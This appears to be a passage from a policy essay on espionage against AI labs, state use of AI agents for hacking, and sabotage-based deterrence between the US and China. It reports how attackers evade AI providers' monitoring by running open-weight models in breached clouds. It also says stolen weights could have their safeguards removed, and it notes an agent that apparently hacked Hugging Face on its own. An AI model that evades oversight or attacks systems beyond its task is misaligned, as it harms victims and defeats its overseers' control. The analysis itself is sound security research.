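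Proofpoint linked the group to China through its malware, its servers and its choice of targets. This evidence is circumstantial and comes from a private company, and China has repeatedly denied American hacking allegations. The hackers approached fewer than ten people, and Proofpoint believes they wanted to learn how the United States makes policy rather than steal technology. Of the three cases, this one looks most like traditional espionage. With early word of a new export control, for example, Beijing could buy the affected chips before the control takes effect.

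The public evidence does not prove that a government gave orders in any of these cases. Such proof would be missing if no government gave orders, but also if a competent intelligence service hid its role. A government may not need to give orders, since an engineer who expects a reward for bringing technology home can act without them. Feith lists investors, research partnerships and talent recruitment among the ways China acquires technology.

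### Vetting, walls and former spies

RAND's five security levels for insights build on its levels for weights. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice. The third adds formal rules for classifying data, programmes to detect disloyal insiders, and networks split into separate zones. The fourth and fifth might require isolated rooms that block stray electronic signals, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

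The main principle at every level above the first is compartmentalization, which means dividing information so that each person or system holds only the part it needs. This makes leaks less likely because fewer people know each secret. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of everyone else. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 87% if 200 people know the secret (1 − 0.99^200), but only about 10% if ten people do.

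Compartmentalization does much less against a spy who is one of the ten people with access. The Manhattan Project practised it strictly, yet Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whom British security had cleared, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb.

The labs have started to build barriers of this kind. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own employees. The company wrote in its filing to go public that people had applied for jobs there under false identities, and warned that states and competitors might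 pressure staff after they joined.

Hiring figures point the same way. Ma cites data from Revelio Labs, which tracks the workforce, on people hired for counter-intelligence work:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | not given | not given | 16 |

Both labs more than doubled their hiring in 2026. The figures count new hires rather than total staff, and the labs were already growing quickly, so the increase does not show how much more of each company's effort goes into security. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Even if all 33 of Anthropic's recruits earned $500,000, their salaries would total only $16.5 million a year.

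### What the government can add

No company can match a major state's intelligence services, so Feith wants Washington to give the leading labs classified warnings, help them with vetting and investigations, and coordinate quickly with them after an incident. In return, the labs would have to meet serious standards for access and monitoring. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage*, reports that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives call the help one-sided.

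Feith's more original proposal concerns companies that the US government has not yet noticed. A start-up crosses what he calls a "counterintelligence threshold" when its technology becomes important enough for Chinese intelligence to want it. He says the government has no systematic way to recognise that moment, and often learns of it only after the company wins a defence contract or suffers a break-in. He proposes that officials look for such companies and offer them a named contact, threat intelligence and voluntary security checks. Companies would face stricter duties only later, for example if they received classified information.

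Deciding where to set the threshold is difficult. If officials set it too low, they will spread scarce investigators across hundreds of firms that no foreign service cares about. If they wait for clear proof that a company is important, Chinese intelligence may infiltrate it first. A government list of companies past the threshold would also be a valuable target for foreign spies.

### The price of secrecy

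The larger drawback of security is that it slows research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the restrictions to become noticeable at the third level and to reshape how a lab works at the fourth and fifth. They think protecting insights hurts productivity more than protecting weights does. A lab can lock weights away on a few servers, but it can protect an idea only by limiting whom researchers talk to, and researchers also use those conversations to find mistakes and get new ideas.

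Foreign-born staff would bear much of the burden. American security clearances generally go only to citizens, so vetting to government standards could shut many researchers out of the most important work. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Suspicion can also drive people away. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of about 1,300 university scientists of Chinese descent, conducted after several years of federal investigations into ties with China. About six in ten said they had thought about leaving the United States.

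Researchers who leave under suspicion can do more damage than a leak. In 1950 the United States withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, over alleged communist ties. He went to China in 1955 and led its missile programme. An AI researcher who left under suspicion would also take years of unwritten knowledge, without stealing any files. This is a strong argument for monitoring how people use sensitive files instead of judging them by where they were born. Feith himself says that security should address conduct and undisclosed affiliations while protecting civil liberties and openness.

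China faces a similar problem. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials when they returned. The Information reported soon after that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Yet DeepSeek publishes its model weights and detailed papers on its methods. China seems to worry more about losing researchers who will produce new ideas, or about what they might say in private, than about rivals reading their published work.

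### Companies as players

Much of the evidence on AI supports Nina Kollars's objection that private actors, rather than states, are the main players. Private companies own the secrets and do most of the guarding, and a private firm exposed TA419. Ding was building his own business. Companies also lose methods to each other without spying, because engineers change jobs and California refuses to enforce most agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor. These job changes may well spread more know-how among American labs than foreign intelligence services ever obtain.

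Jon Lindsay answered Kollars by describing "convergent evolution", in which firms that face the same pressures as states reinvent counter-intelligence for themselves. He would predict the labs' vetting, closed rooms and monitoring of insiders. Anthropic's filing also supports his view, since it names competitors alongside states as a threat to the company's staff. A company that needs much the same defences against both will come to resemble an intelligence service, whether its main rival is a state or another firm.

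"Evolution" is not quite the right word, however, because unrelated species converge when each develops the same trait independently, and the labs are importing theirs. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former director of the National Security Agency sits on its board. Former officials might bring their old habits whether or not the company needs them, so the labs are weaker evidence for Lindsay's explanation than for his conclusion that private rivalry over secrets comes to look like intelligence work.

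The comparison has limits, because a company can dismiss a suspected spy but cannot arrest one, and it has no spies abroad to warn it of a rival's plans. The tacit rules that restrained how Soviet and American services treated each other's families do not obviously protect an engineer whose relatives live under a foreign government. Labs still depend on a state for these things, and RAND expects them to depend on it more at the highest levels of security. Kollars is right about who holds the secrets, but companies cannot defend them alone against a determined foreign service.

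## Using AI to spy and sabotage

A foreign intelligence service that wants an AI lab's secrets can use AI to try to steal them. So far AI has mainly helped spies by letting a few people attack many targets. This scale reopens a dispute in Chesney and colleagues about whether an operation can become very large and still count as intelligence.

Michael Warner thinks intelligence operations are "useful only in modest amounts" because secrecy makes every operation slower and riskier. Yet around the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation in St Petersburg, reached millions of Americans through social media accounts. Cold War radio stations also broadcast to whole countries, but their audiences only listened, whereas Americans who reposted the agency's messages unwittingly took part in its campaign. Warner concludes that operations this large differ in character from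 espionage and covert action.

Jon Lindsay agrees that scale matters but denies that it changes the logic. A deceiver tricks the target into acting against its own interests, and malware that passes for reliable software does this whether it is on one computer or a million. According to Fischerkeller and Harknett, his side also thinks that each target takes separate effort and that valuable ones are harder to fool. Chesney and Smeets suggest another limit, which is that operating at a larger scale may reduce secrecy. They left that idea to later research, and AI now offers a way to test it.

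### What AI does for spies

Breaking into a well-run network used to take several kinds of skilled people. Some studied the target and wrote convincing messages in its staff's language. Others found software weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and solved problems along the way. Analysts then read the stolen material. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) describes state hackers handing much of this work to AI. A Chinese group that Google calls Basin Castle used language models to profile important targets, translate its messages, write malware and fix problems after breaking in.

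Lindsay wrote in 2020 that armies probably had an advantage over "boutique" intelligence agencies in running large-scale operations, because armies know how to standardise people and procedures. AI weakens that advantage, since a small team can run many copies of the same model. SecurityWeek reported that a criminal group used a coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours.

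In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had got into a few of them. MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026* reports Anthropic's estimate that AI agents, models that take a series of steps on their own, did 80 to 90% of the work. People stepped in at four to six critical decisions in each attempt.

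Taken literally, these figures mean the same staff could run five to ten times as many attacks. The real gain was probably smaller, because people had to check the results. Anthropic's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), says Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery.

A year later, at least one group had carried out an attack without people. In September 2026 Google said it had seen no fully autonomous attacks on real targets. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that by November Google had found one, aimed at French media, entertainment and education websites. Google also found a China-linked group building an automated system, probably for espionage.

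A British government test gives the best measure of what models can do without human help. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network that had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

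The institute put the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168, which a specialist on $200,000 a year earns in under two hours. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking, and a setup error gave them a head start. The institute used only one network, and twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, since 0.78^12 is about 5%. No security team was watching, which matters most for the dispute over scale. The test shows that skilled labour has become cheap, but not whether the models could have stayed hidden.

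### More attacks, less secrecy

Real attacks suggest that AI tools are often easy to spot. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC considers the tools fast, thorough and cheap to run at scale, but also noisy (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It had not seen attackers exploit any new kinds of weakness, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of these attacks. Google likewise found that the tools in the automated attack traded stealth for speed.

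Avoiding detection matters more to an intelligence service that hopes to read a ministry's email for years than to a criminal who finishes in six hours. Suppose defenders have a 2% chance of noticing each break-in, and noticing one exposes all the others because they share tools and servers. A campaign of 30 break-ins then has a 55% chance of staying secret (0.98^30), while a campaign of 300 has about a 0.2% chance. AI makes the larger campaign practical without making each break-in harder to detect. The service could use separate tools and servers for each target. That would take more work and offset some of AI's savings, though AI may reduce the extra work too by writing new code each time.

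This evidence weakens one of Lindsay's arguments, because the effort each new target requires is no longer such a firm limit, but it supports his larger point about logic. The NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but not to change their goals much (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). The editors' suggestion about secrecy also holds up so far.

Warner's argument is strongest for propaganda and crude mass attacks, which can succeed even when everyone notices them. In long-term espionage, secrecy still keeps operations small, as he said, so by his own definition they remain intelligence. Stealthier tools would change this, and the NCSC warns that future tools may prioritize stealth. If an intelligence service could attack thousands of targets unnoticed, that would be strong evidence for Warner's view that scale creates something new.

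### Attackers who run their own models

Anthropic could catch the 2025 campaign because the attackers were using its service. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes other operations that Anthropic disrupted up to August 2026, and says the company shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. Attackers who run a model on computers they control avoid this scrutiny.

Google's September 2026 report describes suspected activity of this kind by UNC6508, a China-linked group known for spying on academic, medical and military research institutions. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the group placed open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, inside cloud systems it had already broken into. As a result, no AI company could see the group's requests. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached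 Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) notes that the models also ran on the victims' computing power.

Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues in *Dark models* (2026) that Chinese models make attacks harder to detect and punish. He says that they have weaker safeguards than American models and that their makers do not report criminal misuse. One of his examples is an attack on Taiwan in July 2026, in which up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems over four days and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli security firm that described the attack, could not tell which model the attackers had used. Lee also cites the Taiwanese firm TeamT5, which saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their attacks after giving some of the work to DeepSeek and other open models.

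Lindsay's work supports Lee on one point. He argues that victims struggle to identify an attacker only when they have many suspects and are unwilling to pay for an investigation. If cheap models let more groups carry out sophisticated attacks, there will be more suspects.

But the AI company is only one possible source of evidence. Dream learned a great deal about the Taiwan attack without knowing which model the attacker used, and a large model running in a victim's cloud may show up on the bill. Lee's own account includes a Chinese contractor group that scanned foreign networks from 2018 until the US Justice Department seized its web domains in August 2026. The difficulty of punishing attackers also matters little if Rovner is right that threats seldom stop espionage. The bigger loss is that no company can cut off the attacker's access to the model, a step that requires neither a threat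 nor proof of who is responsible.

Stolen frontier weights would make this problem much worse. A thief could remove the model's safeguards and run it where its maker could not monitor its use, which is close to the conditions of the British test.

AI helps defenders too. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, says it lets them find and fix flaws faster than ever. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. Each fix protects everyone who installs it, so finding one flaw can close a way into thousands of systems.

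Even so, one of Horne's senior colleagues expects attackers to gain more in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* says defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little if an agent crashes a server, while a defender's agent that did so would cause the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. Otto reports that Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws under attack in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. Better detection may explain some of that increase, but the figures suggest defenders are not yet ahead.

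### Sabotage as a deterrent

One proposal for AI would use sabotage as a threat, a use that Rovner has reason to doubt. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return.

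They argue that a state that built a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might use it to overpower its rivals or might lose control of it. Either outcome would threaten the rivals' survival, so the rivals would try to disable the project before it succeeded. They could start with espionage and covert sabotage of the model's training, move on to open cyber attacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. A government that expected this would see little point in racing for dominance.

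Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states are already in roughly this position. They want governments to make it more stable by spelling out the steps of escalation, building data centres away from cities and giving one another ways to check on their AI projects.

Rovner's work suggests a problem with the covert steps, because sabotage that stays secret cannot serve as a threat. Engineers may take a spoiled training run for an ordinary bug, and then their government learns nothing about where the limits are. If the saboteur claims responsibility, the lab will look for the weakness and fix it. The sabotage at Natanz damaged Iran's centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium.

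Another part of Rovner's reasoning favours MAIM. A spy who fails can cheaply try again, but a bid for AI dominance would cost many billions of dollars, so a government might well hesitate if it expected to lose the investment. Poznansky's point that rivals can often see covert action also supports MAIM, although covert action is still a weak signal. Open attacks would send a much clearer message, but they could start a war, because Rovner thinks ferocious retaliation is believable when the target is a power plant.

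In the RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticise the nuclear comparison because mutual assured destruction discourages a state from using weapons it already has, while MAIM would require a state to strike first, at something its rival was still building. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt that a state would see the danger in time or could be confident of stopping it. Jason Ross Arnold expands on the problem of detection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He argues that a government that watches chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough in methods, or mistake ordinary research for a bid for dominance and attack without cause.

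Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work with imperfect information, and that a project on this scale would involve too many people and too much equipment to hide from foreign spies. They add that nuclear powers also lived with vague red lines, and that governments can make the lines around AI clearer by talking to each other.

The weak security of AI companies supports this reply, because a lab that is easy to steal from is also easy to watch. But MAIM would then become less stable as the labs improve their security. A lab that kept its methods secret from Chinese intelligence would also leave Beijing unsure how close the lab was to a superintelligence.

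MAIM has another weakness that better information would not fix. A threat of sabotage restrains a lab only if the lab's government believes that restraint will prevent sabotage, but ordinary competition gives each side a reason to sabotage the other anyway. Given China's half-year lag, sabotage that delayed the leading American lab by six months would roughly close the gap, which would benefit China even if the lab were nowhere near a superintelligence.

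### Could rules of the game form?

Tacit rules like those of the Cold War could provide some of that missing reassurance. The United States and China have at least begun to talk. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that, after a September summit, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents.

Such a channel could be useful even if neither side spied any less. Otto mentions an incident in the summer of 2026 in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, apparently without aiming at specific targets. If an American company's agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing could easily mistake it for espionage. Washington could use the channel to explain that the hack was an accident. But a government caught spying would say the same thing, so Beijing would probably want to see the agent's records.

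The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is a precedent. American and Soviet warships kept shadowing each other, but their navies agreed on how to avoid collisions.

Governments have disclosed little about the talks since September. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. None of these remarks mentions stealing model weights or sabotaging AI labs.

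If rules do form, they will probably first cover conduct that both sides can recognise, such as attacks on a data centre's power supply or threats against an engineer's family. A rule against sabotaging training runs would be much harder to establish, because the victim might not be able to tell sabotage from a bug.
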